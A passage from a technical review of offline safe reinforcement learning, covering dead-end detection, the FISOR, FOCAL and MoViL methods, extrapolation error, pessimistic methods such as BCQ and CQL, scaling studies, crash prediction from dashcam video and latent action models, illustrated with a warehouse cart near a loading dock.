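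A retrospective study cannot settle which explanation is right. Nobody knows what would have happened to these patients under a different treatment, so the 12% is the networks' estimate of harm that nobody observed. Nobody can confirm that a particular patient was in a dead end either, because that would mean trying every possible course of treatment on the same person. For patients who died, the study treated the last recorded entry as the death, but the actual death might have come hours or days later, for example when a patient asked to stop treatment. The study did not test the system at another hospital or ask clinicians to review the treatments the system advised against. Its results justify a second look at a flagged patient, which is how Fatemi and colleagues say doctors should use the flags.

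Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) tried to give earlier warnings in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their version predicts a range of outcomes for each treatment and averages only the worst of them, for example the worst tenth. It also lowers the estimates for treatments that are rare in the records, because an ordinary learner tends to overvalue them. On newer records of 6,188 sepsis patients, it raised flags about 10 hours earlier on average. The score for distinguishing patients who died from survivors rose from 0.66 to 0.79, on a standard scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.

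Adding only the correction for rare treatments to the original method raised the score to 0.77, so most of that gain did not require predicting a range of outcomes. This makes sense, because a patient either dies or survives. If the risk of death is 4%, deaths make up 40% of the worst tenth of outcomes, and if it is 10% or more, they make up all of it. Averaging the worst tenth therefore magnifies the risk and triggers earlier alarms, but with exact estimates it could not rank patients any better. The alarms also came earlier for survivors. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments.

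### From warnings to policies

Unlike a warning system, which can leave the decision to a doctor, the cart has to choose an action itself. FISOR chooses actions differently in feasible and infeasible states. In a feasible state, it imitates logged actions that earned a high reward and gives no weight to any action that leads out of the feasible set. In an infeasible state, it ignores reward and favours the logged actions that lead to the least harm. When FISOR's designers removed the training for infeasible states, average harm rose on all six tasks, in one case from 0.26 to 4.61 times the permitted limit. This training helps because learned boundaries are inexact and, in these simulations, an agent that has entered a forbidden area can usually drive out again, though it couldn't escape from a true dead end.

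FISOR looks for the safest action only among those in the log, because its hazard estimates for actions nobody took would be guesses. To find the lowest hazard among the logged actions, it penalizes overestimating an action's hazard more than underestimating it, by a factor of nine with the usual setting. This pulls the estimate for the state down towards the hazard of its safest logged actions.

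The pull is weaker than it sounds. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* introduced FOCAL, a successor to FISOR, in November 2026. Like FISOR, it scores an unsafe state as 25 instead of 1. Suppose the cart is at speed 3 with 3 free cells, and some logged drivers braked there while the rest kept going. With these settings, even if the learner scored every later state correctly, it would class this state as feasible only if at least about 73% of the drivers had braked. It would therefore mistake a real last chance to brake for a dead end if most drivers had missed it. This error makes the cart too cautious, which is safer than the opposite error.

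*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also from November 2026, avoids the problem by learning a series of yes-or-no answers. Its method, MoViL, starts with all states that are safe now, keeps only those from which some logged action leads to another state in the set, and repeats. With the cart at speed 4, the first round leaves states with at least 3 free cells, the second those with at least 5 and the third those with at least 6. Further rounds remove nothing. MoViL keeps a state if an estimated 10% or more of the logged actions there lead to another state in the set, or if a recorded run continued safely from it for as many steps as the current round requires.

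The MoViL paper compared the two approaches on a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle, for which the researchers could calculate the correct answer. FISOR classed 5.5% of the safe states as unsafe but never classed an unsafe state as safe, the kind of mistake that would cause a crash. MoViL was more accurate overall, classing 0.6% of the safe states as unsafe and 0.4% of the unsafe ones as safe.

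FOCAL estimates the feasible value much as FISOR does but trains the agent differently to act on it. FISOR produces an action by gradually refining random noise, while FOCAL produces one in a single pass. FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions, discards those with a hazard value above zero and takes the one with the highest expected reward. If none are left, it takes the least hazardous one. It also varies the candidates less when the state is close to the boundary. For 1,000 steps of one walking task, FOCAL took 1.4 seconds and FISOR about 18, a difference that matters for a machine that has to brake in time.

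### Results on shared benchmarks

Researchers compare these methods on a collection of logs called DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. DSRL contains more than 75,000 runs from 38 simulated tasks in three groups. In Safety-Gymnasium, robots reach targets while avoiding hazards or run without exceeding a speed limit. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots follow set paths. In MetaDrive, cars drive through traffic.

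The FOCAL paper used 26 of the tasks. The table lists average reward, then average cost as a multiple of the limit, so a cost above 1 exceeds the limit. Imitation means copying everything in the log, good and bad.

| Group | Imitation | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| MetaDrive | 0.40 / 3.21 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

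In the comparison, only FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the cost limit on every task. FOCAL earned clearly more reward than FISOR in the two robot groups, but in the driving group it earned no more and had nearly three times the cost. The MoViL paper used the 17 Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive tasks with a limit of 10 units of cost per run, twice the FOCAL paper's limit for those tasks. MoViL stayed within the limit on all 17. Its average cost was at most 4% of the limit, and it earned more reward on average than FISOR.

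The methods aim for zero violations, but they can pass with some because the benchmark allows up to 5 or 10 units of cost per run. FISOR passed one navigation task with an average cost of about 8 per run. That may be acceptable for a simulated robot that strays into a marked zone, but the same standard would be useless for falls from a dock.

The FOCAL paper also checked how often its hazard estimates were wrong. On three tasks with violations, FOCAL had classed the chosen action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation. Some of these actions may have been safe, with the agent making its mistake later. Even so, the paper states that FOCAL does not guarantee safety in each state.

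Methods that use a budget have improved as well. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a model that predicts the next action from the recent past, and it met the cost limit on 35 of the 38 tasks. They trained it only on runs that stayed within the budget, so it learns what compliant runs look like but never estimates where the dead ends are. Chemingui and colleagues, whose method also uses a budget, accept that FISOR is safe under tight limits but criticise its low reward. FOCAL and MoViL have since weakened that criticism.

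### The need for recorded failures

Every method here for finding dead ends needs a log that contains failures. The sepsis records had many, since almost one patient in ten died. The DSRL logs have even more, because Liu and colleagues produced them by training simulated agents under many different cost limits. In the three running tasks for which the FOCAL paper gives a figure, fewer than 3% of the runs were free of violations.

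The FOCAL paper tested the effect of fewer failures by keeping only the lowest-cost 20% of runs in each of these tasks. FOCAL still had no violations, but its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on one task and from 0.83 to 0.27 on another, and hardly changed on the third. Even these runs had an average cost of 10 to 19, so the test shows little about logs with almost no failures.

A warehouse with careful drivers may have a log with no falls, in which case the backward calculation has no starting point. Every state the cart has recorded scores −1, and speed 3 with 2 free cells looks as safe as standing still.

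## What goes wrong when the learner leaves the record

Even a log with many falls leaves out most of what a cart can do. Coverage is the extent to which the record contains the states the learned policy will meet and the actions it will choose. It depends on the policy as well as the log, so the same recordings might cover a policy that copies the drivers but not one that takes corners faster. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the machine meets in use.

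Poor coverage leads to two kinds of failure. The cart may misjudge an action that no driver took, such as accelerating beside the edge, even though drivers passed through that state thousands of times. Small errors may also carry the cart somewhere no driver went, such as half a metre nearer the drop and at an odd angle, where all its estimates are guesses. A method that fixes the first failure may not fix the second.

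### Actions that nobody took

An ordinary reinforcement learner estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. Its usual update, called Q-learning, is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + γ max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

The left side involves only logged actions, but the maximum on the right covers every action available in the next state, including those that nobody took. The network estimates the values of those untried actions by generalising from other entries. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and trace it partly to missing data. A log may also contain an action too few times to show how often each outcome follows, and training gives most weight to the situations the drivers met most often, which may not be those the new policy will meet.

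These errors need not favour high values, but taking the maximum favours overestimates. Suppose three actions are equally good and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. The highest estimate is too high seven times in eight, and on average it exceeds the true value by 7.5 points. The update then passes this excess back to the estimates for earlier states. When a learner instead looks for the action with the lowest estimated hazard, it tends to pick one whose danger it has underestimated. FISOR reduces this risk by considering only logged actions.

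A learner that acts will try an overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate. A learner that never acts can't correct itself this way, and more training on the same log can make its errors worse. Fujimoto and colleagues showed this with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They trained a standard agent on three datasets: a million varied steps from another agent's training, the steps a second agent took while both were learning, and a million steps by an expert. In all three cases, the agent that only read the data did much worse than the agent that produced it. When trained on the expert's data, it soon began choosing actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew without limit.

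### Small errors that carry the cart off course

A learner can avoid estimating values altogether and simply copy the drivers. It then faces the second failure. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a copier's extra cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. The argument is short. Let the copier choose a wrong action with probability ε per step, measured on the states the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most *T*ε. A run with a mistake can cost at most *T* more than the expert's run. So the expected extra cost is at most

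*T* × *T*ε = *T*²ε.

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound is 100, the cost of failing at every step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a second bound, *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 1, the extra cost over the same 100 steps is at most 1. In this second bound, ε is the error rate on the states that the copier itself visits, so a low error rate on the expert's states is not enough to guarantee it.

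The table compares the two bounds with a simple bad case, in which the first mistake takes the cart off the recorded route and every step from then on has a loss of 1.

| Steps | Errors do not compound (*u* = 1) | First mistake ruins the rest of the run | Upper bound *T*²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

The size of *u* depends on where the mistake happens. In the middle of a wide aisle, a driver could correct a bad turn within a second or two. Beside the dock, one wrong action can put the cart in a dead end, and then *u* can be as large as the whole remaining task. The guarantee for copying is therefore weakest near a hazard.

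Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The copier drives, an expert gives the right action for each state it reached, and the copier retrains on the enlarged dataset. They tried it on a kart-racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where a crash does no harm. In a warehouse, the cart would have to make its mistakes on the real floor, so it would no longer be learning from observation alone.

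The quadratic bound suits problems where the agent chooses from a short list of actions. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles and brake pressures do, errors can grow much faster. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic copier's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a system that damps small disturbances by itself. For example, an error of one millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

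The proof uses two systems with different experts. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilize the other system, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would fail to copy the expert. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy tested. The result applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as copying, because it depends on the form of the learned policy and not on how the learner arrived at it.

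Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less when the policy committed to several actions at a time or drew its actions from a more flexible distribution. They also proved that plain copying works if the expert's runs are spread out enough. For example, a driver who wanders a little and steers back leaves a record of corrections, which a straight run lacks. But these more complex policies don't help in general if the system is unstable, meaning that small disturbances grow unless somebody counteracts them. For such systems, they proved that no method that uses only expert recordings can avoid exponential growth of errors.

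Engineers can also create artificial corrections. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, altered a robot's reading of its position and trained it to rejoin the demonstrated path later in its planned movement. This made robots more robust to drift across 51 simulated manipulation tasks, with no new demonstrations. But nobody tries out the artificial recoveries before training on them. If the altered position put the cart past the point where it could brake in time, the training would teach it a recovery that can't work.

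### Two agents with the same experience

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Held and Hein's kitten experiment to learning programs. An active agent played an Atari video game and learned from the results. A passive agent of the same design, starting from different random weights, trained on the same batches of experience in the same order but could not influence the active agent's actions. The researchers regularly let each agent play alone to measure its score. They ran the experiment on 57 games, with up to 200 million steps of play in each.

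The passive agents generally failed to learn well from data that had been sufficient for their active partners. After 100 million steps, the two agents in a pair preferred different actions in more than 75% of recorded states, averaged over the games. They mostly agreed on the value of the active agent's preferred action, but agreed less about the alternatives. In about 12 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and these overestimates grew during training. Several actions are often equally good in an Atari game, so many of the disagreements must have been harmless, but enough were harmful to lower the passive agents' scores.

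In a second version, the forked tandem, the researchers trained one agent for part of the usual time and then made an identical copy. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy kept learning from that play. The copy was already competent, and exactly as good as the player it learned from, yet its scores fell quickly in all but the easiest games. They fell more slowly when the copy learned instead from a fixed store of the last million steps, which came from many successive versions of the agent. Pong was one of the games where scores held up. Ostrovski and colleagues point out that it has only three actions, and that in much of the game no action has an irreversible effect. Mistakes on a loading dock are often harder to undo.

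They then tested three possible causes. The first was bootstrapping, which means updating estimates towards other estimates, as the Q-learning rule does. They gave the passive agent the active agent's estimates as targets, so both networks trained towards the same numbers. The passive agent stopped overestimating relative to its partner, but its scores improved only slightly. In the forked version, they also dropped bootstrapping and trained the copy to predict the scores that had actually followed each action. Its predictions for the recorded play became accurate, but its performance still collapsed when it played for itself. The failure therefore doesn't require bootstrapping, although bootstrapping can make it worse.

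The data mattered much more. When the active agent took random actions more often, the passive agent came closer to matching it, because the record contained more of the alternative actions. The game also sometimes repeated the previous command instead of carrying out the new one, but this randomness made no substantial difference. A larger store of past experience helped somewhat, mostly by postponing the decline.

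The third possible cause was the way the network generalises. In simple control tasks, the gap between the agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training did not explain the gap. When the passive agent used the first four of the active network's five layers and trained only the last, it performed as well as the active agent. The gap also shrank greatly, and closed in some games, when the passive agent learned to copy the active agent's values for every action, including those not taken. Together these tests suggest that the network extrapolates badly where the record contains little data.

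When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap narrowed substantially, and at 50% it vanished. The agent's own play includes the actions it wrongly rates highly and their results, and in a video game it can try those actions without doing any harm.

### Assuming the worst about unrecorded actions

The passive agents in these experiments had no protection against their own extrapolation errors. Pessimism provides some protection by assigning low value to actions with little data in the record. One family of methods restricts which actions the policy may choose, and another lowers the estimated values of unusual actions.

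Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, is of the restricting kind. It first trains a generative model to propose actions like those the drivers took in a given state. In use, it draws *n* proposals *a*_1, …, *a*_*n*, adjusts each by a small amount ξ_*i*, and picks the one with the highest estimated value:

π(*s*) = the best of *a*_*i* + ξ_*i* according to *Q*, with every |ξ_*i*| ≤ Φ.

The Q-learning update uses the same restricted choice in place of the maximum, so the values of very unfamiliar actions never affect it. BCQ copies the drivers if it has one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if it has many proposals and a large Φ. It also trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate, which penalises unfamiliar states where the two networks disagree.

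Restricting the learner to the record limits what it can gain. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when the data came from a single behaviour policy, the restricted methods available at the time did no better than that policy.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lower the values instead. Their method, CQL, chooses *Q* to minimise

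α { E[*Q*(*s*, *a*_π)] − E[*Q*(*s*, *a*_log)] } + ½ E[(*Q*(*s*, *a*_log) − *y*)²].

Here *a*_π is an action drawn from the learned policy, *a*_log is a logged action, and *y* is the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The last term fits the log. The first pushes down the values of actions the policy favours, the second pushes up those of actions the drivers took, and α sets the strength of both. If the learner could store a separate number for each state and action, the minimum would be at

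*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *y* − α [π(*a* | *s*) / π_β(*a* | *s*) − 1].

Suppose that at some point near the dock, drivers braked 90% of the time and kept their speed 10% of the time, while the learned policy does each half the time. With α = 1, the value of keeping speed falls by 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4, and the value of braking rises by about 0.44. The policy's average value falls by about 1.8, but it would not change if the policy matched the drivers. Kumar and colleagues reported final rewards two to five times those of earlier methods on many tasks.

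Pessimism in this sense differs from caution. If the example were reversed, so that 90% of the drivers kept their speed and only 10% braked, CQL would lower the value of a policy that always brakes by 1/0.1 − 1 = 9, because braking would be the unusual action. It would learn to brake only if the recorded falls made the reward advantage of braking large enough to outweigh the penalty. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a related weakness in CQL, which did worse on two simulated walking and running robots as the share of random behaviour in the log grew.

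The penalty can also lower values too far. *RankQ* (2026) points out that CQL sets no limit on how much it lowers the value of an unseen action. After enough training, the values can drop so steeply away from the logged actions that they distort the policy's learning, and some good actions end up with very low values.

### What pessimism guarantees

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in finite, deterministic worlds, a simplified version of BCQ does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the log. Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, then with high probability CQL does not overestimate its policy's value in any logged state. The α required shrinks as the log grows.

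CQL's guarantee applies to the policy's average over actions. The estimate for a single action can still be too high, as it was for braking in the first example above. A harsher version of the method, without the term that raises the estimates for logged actions, gives a guarantee for every action, but its estimates are lower. Both versions assume that the drivers sometimes took each action the method penalises, because the ratio in the formula has no finite value if π_β is zero. Neither guarantee covers states outside the log, and Kumar and colleagues note that the policy may still drift into such states in use.

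Theorists measure coverage with the concentrability coefficient, which Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the theory, writes as *C*\*. In a common definition,

*C*\* = max over *s* and *a* of *d*\*(*s*, *a*) / *d*_log(*s*, *a*),

where *d*\* is how often the best policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and *d*_log is how often the log contains that pair. If the best policy brakes at the last chance once in 1,000 steps, and such an entry appears once in 100,000 logged steps, *C*\* is at least 100. The amount of data needed grows with *C*\* and with the length of the task, and halving the permitted loss of reward requires about four times as much data. The benefit of pessimism is that the log needs to cover only one good policy. Without it, the learner must be able to rule out every bad policy that looks good by mistake, so the log would have to cover those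 as well.

When the log contains none of the best policy's actions in some important state, *C*\* is infinite, and Steier notes that no method can then reliably improve on the drivers without further assumptions. For example, two warehouses could produce identical recordings even though an untried left turn beside the dock leads down a ramp in one and over the edge in the other. Any learner will adopt the same policy in both, so it will either fall in one or miss the ramp in the other, however many more runs the same drivers record.

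A learner that uses function approximation (one that generalises between states) may be unable to learn efficiently even when the log covers the states well in the ordinary sense. Wang, Foster and Kakade proved this in 2020, as Ostrovski and colleagues report, and it holds even if the true values are a simple weighted sum of features that the learner knows. The stronger conditions that would make efficient learning possible rarely hold in practice.

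All these guarantees concern expected reward, so a policy that meets one could still have an occasional fall.

### A harmless novelty and a changed floor

Suppose the owner opens a new aisle that is wide, dry and far from the dock. No driver has recorded a run there. CQL applies its penalty only at logged states, so the cart's behaviour in the aisle depends on how the network generalises. BCQ's two networks may give different estimates for the aisle, and if they do, the cart will keep to its old route. If that route runs along the dock, avoiding the unfamiliar aisle makes the cart less safe.

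A designer could make the cart stop in any unfamiliar state, which would be reasonable in an empty aisle but dangerous on a railway crossing. The cart would also stop constantly, since almost every real situation is new in some respect. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that novelty is a poor measure of trouble. The study used an agent's prediction error as a sign of unfamiliar states and found that high error was sometimes harmless, because the task did not need exact predictions or the agent happened to act correctly anyway. The same problem affects penalties for uncertainty in learned world models, a related form of pessimism.

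The opposite case, in which a dangerous state looks familiar, is worse for the cart. Suppose cleaners wax the floor beside the dock, and braking from speed 3 now takes 4 free cells instead of 3. The log contains hundreds of runs in which drivers braked with 3 free cells and stopped in time. If the cart's sensors don't register the wax, the state looks identical to the recorded one, where braking is the most common action, so no pessimistic method will rule it out. The cart brakes as the drivers did and goes over the edge. Even if a sensor registers a slight change in the floor's shine, the network may treat it as irrelevant because shine never mattered in the log.

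Collecting more runs on the old floor would only make the cart more confident. Pessimism depends on how much evidence the log contains about an action, and the theory assumes that *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the way the world responds, is the same in use as in the recordings. A wider safety margin would help here, such as a minimum of 5 free cells at speed 3, but someone who knows how slippery floors can get would have to set it. Confounding may also have led a learner to tie safety to the wrong feature of the scene from the start.

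### Larger models and larger logs

The tandem experiments of 2021 used small networks by present standards, but Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in 2025 when they repeated the design with DreamerV3, an agent that practises inside a learned world model. On 31 tasks involving simulated robots and simple games, agents that learned from another agent's data generally did worse than the agent that had collected it. In a maze task, they compared how often the training data contained the places along each agent's final route. The median was 650 visits for the active agent, 54.5 for a passive agent that could draw on the full record from the start, and 37 for a passive agent that received the record in its original order. Both passive agents had entered places they had little data on, and both failed the task.

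Some of the gap remained even when the passive agents used the active agent's world model. Training only on the later, more expert half of the record widened the gap. Data from an agent that explored for its own sake helped passive agents in many tasks. On harder tasks, though, this data contained too much irrelevant behaviour, and a mixture of exploration and work on the task did better.

Increasing scale alone has had mixed results. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) gave standard offline methods up to a billion steps of data on four difficult simulated robot tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. They chose data that covered the tasks well, which removed the main difficulty discussed so far. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and none made any progress on the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. Enlarging one method's networks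 to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but did not solve them.

Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. An error in one estimate enters the target for the step before, and so on back to the start. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, put this exactly: along a fixed sequence of steps, the error in the first value equals the sum of the one-step errors that follow. If those errors behave like independent noise, the typical total over *H* steps is

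√(*H* × *L*),

where *L* is the average squared error per step. With *L* = 0.01, the typical one-step error is 0.1. Over 100 steps it adds up to 1, and over 10,000 steps to 10, although the training loss looks equally small in both cases. A learner could thus fit its log well and still misjudge a danger that lies far ahead.

Following the log for several steps before consulting an estimate shortens the chain. Park and colleagues found that this made larger datasets much more useful. But the estimate then includes whatever the drivers did next, good or bad. Xu and colleagues' method follows the log only while each recorded action seems at least as good as the best of several alternatives similar to the logged actions. It did better on long simulated tasks than methods that follow the log for a fixed number of steps, although most of its estimates used only one or a few logged steps.

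Simply enlarging the network can also make its value estimates worse. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) found this in *TQL* with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one case, the success rate fell from 46% to 6%. The larger networks had come to rely on only a handful of their inputs. When Dong and colleagues trained the network to spread its attention more widely, performance rose by up to 43% from the smallest size to the largest.

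Other results are more encouraging. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes a single network with up to 80 million parameters that learned 40 Atari games from logs and exceeded the human reference score overall. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) reports large gains between 32 million and 308 million parameters, then little more at 736 million, though the largest model trained with smaller batches. The models were tested in environments from the training data, so this is weak evidence about leaving the record. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models on both familiar and new tasks in a simulated warehouse with several robots. Their scores relative to agents that had learned by acting improved steadily on both kinds of task as model size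 increased from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters.

Larger models can therefore narrow the gap when the training method suits them. None of these scaling studies trained matched active and passive agents on the same data, so none shows how much of the original tandem effect would remain in a very large model. They also measured task success, not harm. A model of any size can't tell which of the two warehouses has the ramp unless it has knowledge from outside the log.

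In both tandem studies, the most reliable remedy was to let the learner collect some of its own data. Chen and colleagues restored the passive agents' performance by adding about 10% of self-collected data at regular intervals, or slightly under 6% on average when the agent collected more only after its prediction error rose. For a log of a million steps, 6% is 60,000 steps, or about 100 minutes of driving at ten steps a second, which a warehouse could easily spare. But the agent in the study decided when to collect data by running its policy and seeing where its predictions failed, and the cart's predictions would sometimes fail beside the edge.

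## Video that does not show which actions were taken

Video could fill many of the gaps in a log. The warehouse's ceiling camera may have years of footage of the dock, including drivers, loads and wet floors that never appear in the cart's own logs. A learner can use this footage as it is to predict accidents. To learn how to avoid them, it has to work out the unrecorded actions from their visible effects.

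### Predicting a crash from dashcam footage

According to *Observe Before You Alert* (2026), many warning systems in cars rely on simple measures such as time to collision. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a gap of 20 metres closing at 10 metres a second leaves two seconds. Newer systems learn the signs of danger from footage of real crashes, which are missing from careful drivers' logs.

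*Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes BADAS-2.0, a system from the dashcam company Nexar that uses two seconds of video to estimate the probability that the car carrying the camera is about to crash. Its training set contains 178,500 labelled videos, about 24,100 of them positive examples. To find rare events, the team ran an earlier version of the system on millions of unlabelled drives and had people check the clips it rated as risky. The labels give the type and time of each event, but not what the driver did with the pedals.

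On a test set of 888 clips chosen for unusual dangers, such as animals, cyclists and fog, BADAS-2.0 warned before 91.3% of the events. The warnings came an average of 1.31 seconds ahead, enough time for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel about 18 metres. For animals, it warned before 78.9% of the events, with an average of 0.84 seconds of warning. These averages exclude missed events, so a worse system can look better. The smallest version of the model had a longer average warning time, 1.46 seconds, because it missed more of the events that developed late.

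On a separate test of 1,344 clips, BADAS-2.0 raised a false alarm in 4.6% of the safe clips, compared with 10.9% for the earlier version. The clips last about ten seconds, so a driver would get about 17 false alarms an hour at the same rate. Ordinary driving may be easier to judge than the test clips, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would probably still be false.

Much of the system's skill comes from video without labels. Before training the smallest version to recognise crashes, the team trained it to fill in hidden parts of 2.25 million unlabelled driving videos. This raised its average precision, a score with a maximum of 1, from 0.69 to 0.97. A model can therefore learn a lot about how traffic scenes develop just by predicting them.

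Longer warnings are much harder to give. In *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation*, Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce a risk score that rises as a crash approaches. With false positives capped at 10%, it gave about 1.1 seconds of warning on average. On the larger of two test sets, its accuracy score, out of 1, was 0.89 at the moment of impact, 0.47 one second earlier and 0.20 1.5 seconds before impact. The researchers set the target risk to zero until two seconds before each crash, then raised it along a fixed curve. The model's score therefore measures closeness to a crash on that curve, not the probability of one.

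Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RiskProp*, avoid choosing such a curve. In a crash video, they label only the collision frame, as 1, and an early frame, as 0. For each frame in between, the training target is the model's own estimate for the next frame, so high risk estimates gradually spread backwards from the collision. Training also penalises the model if its estimate falls as the crash approaches.

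This resembles the backward calculation that finds dead ends in a log, but without the minimum over actions, because the video doesn't show which actions were taken. It estimates how such scenes end when people drive as they did in the footage. A frame with a high score might show a true dead end, or a moment when braking would have kept the driver safe.

### From predicting a crash to avoiding it

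Goldshmidt and colleagues acknowledge that BADAS-2.0 does not model which evasive action would remove the risk. To recommend an action, such as braking immediately, they trained a separate language model on several thousand frames described by human annotators, who supplied the knowledge of what to do. Its recommendation matched the annotators' in 43.6% of test cases, which probably understates the agreement because the wording had to match exactly.

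Suppose the gap between the cart and the vehicle ahead is closing. The cart may have sped up, or the other vehicle may have braked. A crash predictor can give the same correct warning in both cases, but easing off the throttle may be enough if the cart sped up, while the cart has to brake if the other vehicle is stopping. The motion of the floor in the video hints at the cart's own speed, but a learner must still find out which changes in the picture its controls can produce.

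In the notation used earlier, unlabelled video shows how often one state follows another:

*P*(*s*′ | *s*) = Σ_*a* π_β(*a* | *s*) *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).

To choose an action, the cart needs the last factor, which gives the outcome of each action separately. The video shows only the sum.

In two hypothetical warehouses, one in ten carts that approach an edge at a certain speed goes over it. In the first, braking always works, but one driver in ten forgets to brake. In the second, every driver brakes, but the brakes fail one time in ten. The footage looks the same in both, with nine carts stopping and the tenth rolling over the edge. A cart can approach at that speed in the first warehouse as long as it brakes, but it should never do so in the second.

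Most actions leave visible evidence in the video, and two methods use it to infer which actions were taken. No method can recover an action that leaves no such evidence.

### Labelling video with an inverse model

The first method starts with a small set of recordings that include the driver's commands. The researchers use these to train an inverse model, which estimates the action taken at a given moment from the frames before and after it. They then run the model over the unlabelled video to label each step with an estimated action. Finally, they train a policy on the enlarged dataset as though the estimates were real labels.

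This works because recognising an action is easier than predicting it. A policy has to predict whether a driver will turn left, while the inverse model is also given the view from a moment later, when the cart already points left. In 2022, Baker and colleagues applied the method on a large scale, under the name Video PreTraining, to train an agent to play the computer game Minecraft from videos of people playing it. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues found in 2023 that labels for 10% of the runs could be enough to match the performance of a fully labelled dataset. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) describes both results, but also reports that inverse models shown new moving backgrounds estimated actions less accurately than a method that had also trained on the unlabelled video.

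The labelled set may also lack the actions that matter most near a hazard. If nobody braked hard during the few labelled hours, an inverse model will probably label an emergency stop as one of the gentler stops in its training data. The model can also mislabel braking on a wet floor. If the wheels lock and the cart slides on at nearly the same speed, the frames look as though the driver had not braked. The policy would then learn from the false label that drivers in this situation do nothing.

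### Inferring actions without labels

The second method postpones the need for labels. It trains two models together on pairs of successive frames, *o* and *o*′:

*z* = inverse model(*o*, *o*′)

predicted *o*′ = forward model(*o*, *z*).

The inverse model compresses the change between the frames into a short code, *z*, called a latent action. The forward model predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Training reduces the average squared error of the prediction, E[‖predicted *o*′ − *o*′‖²]. The code has to be short because otherwise the inverse model could copy the second frame into it. If the driver's action explains most of the change between frames, a short code reduces the error most by describing that action.

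The researchers then train a policy to predict the code from the current frame, much as they would train it to predict a real action. At this point, the policy might have learned that drivers near the dock usually do "number 7", but not that number 7 means braking. The researchers use a small set of labelled recordings to train a decoder that converts codes to real commands. The standard version of this method is called LAPO.

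Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed when the code describes the action and when it describes something else. They replaced the neural networks with linear functions and assumed that

*o*′ = *o* + *q* + ε,

where *q* is the change caused by the agent's action and ε is every other change. If neither depends on the current observation, training the two models is equivalent to principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The code records the largest variations in *q* + ε, whoever caused them.

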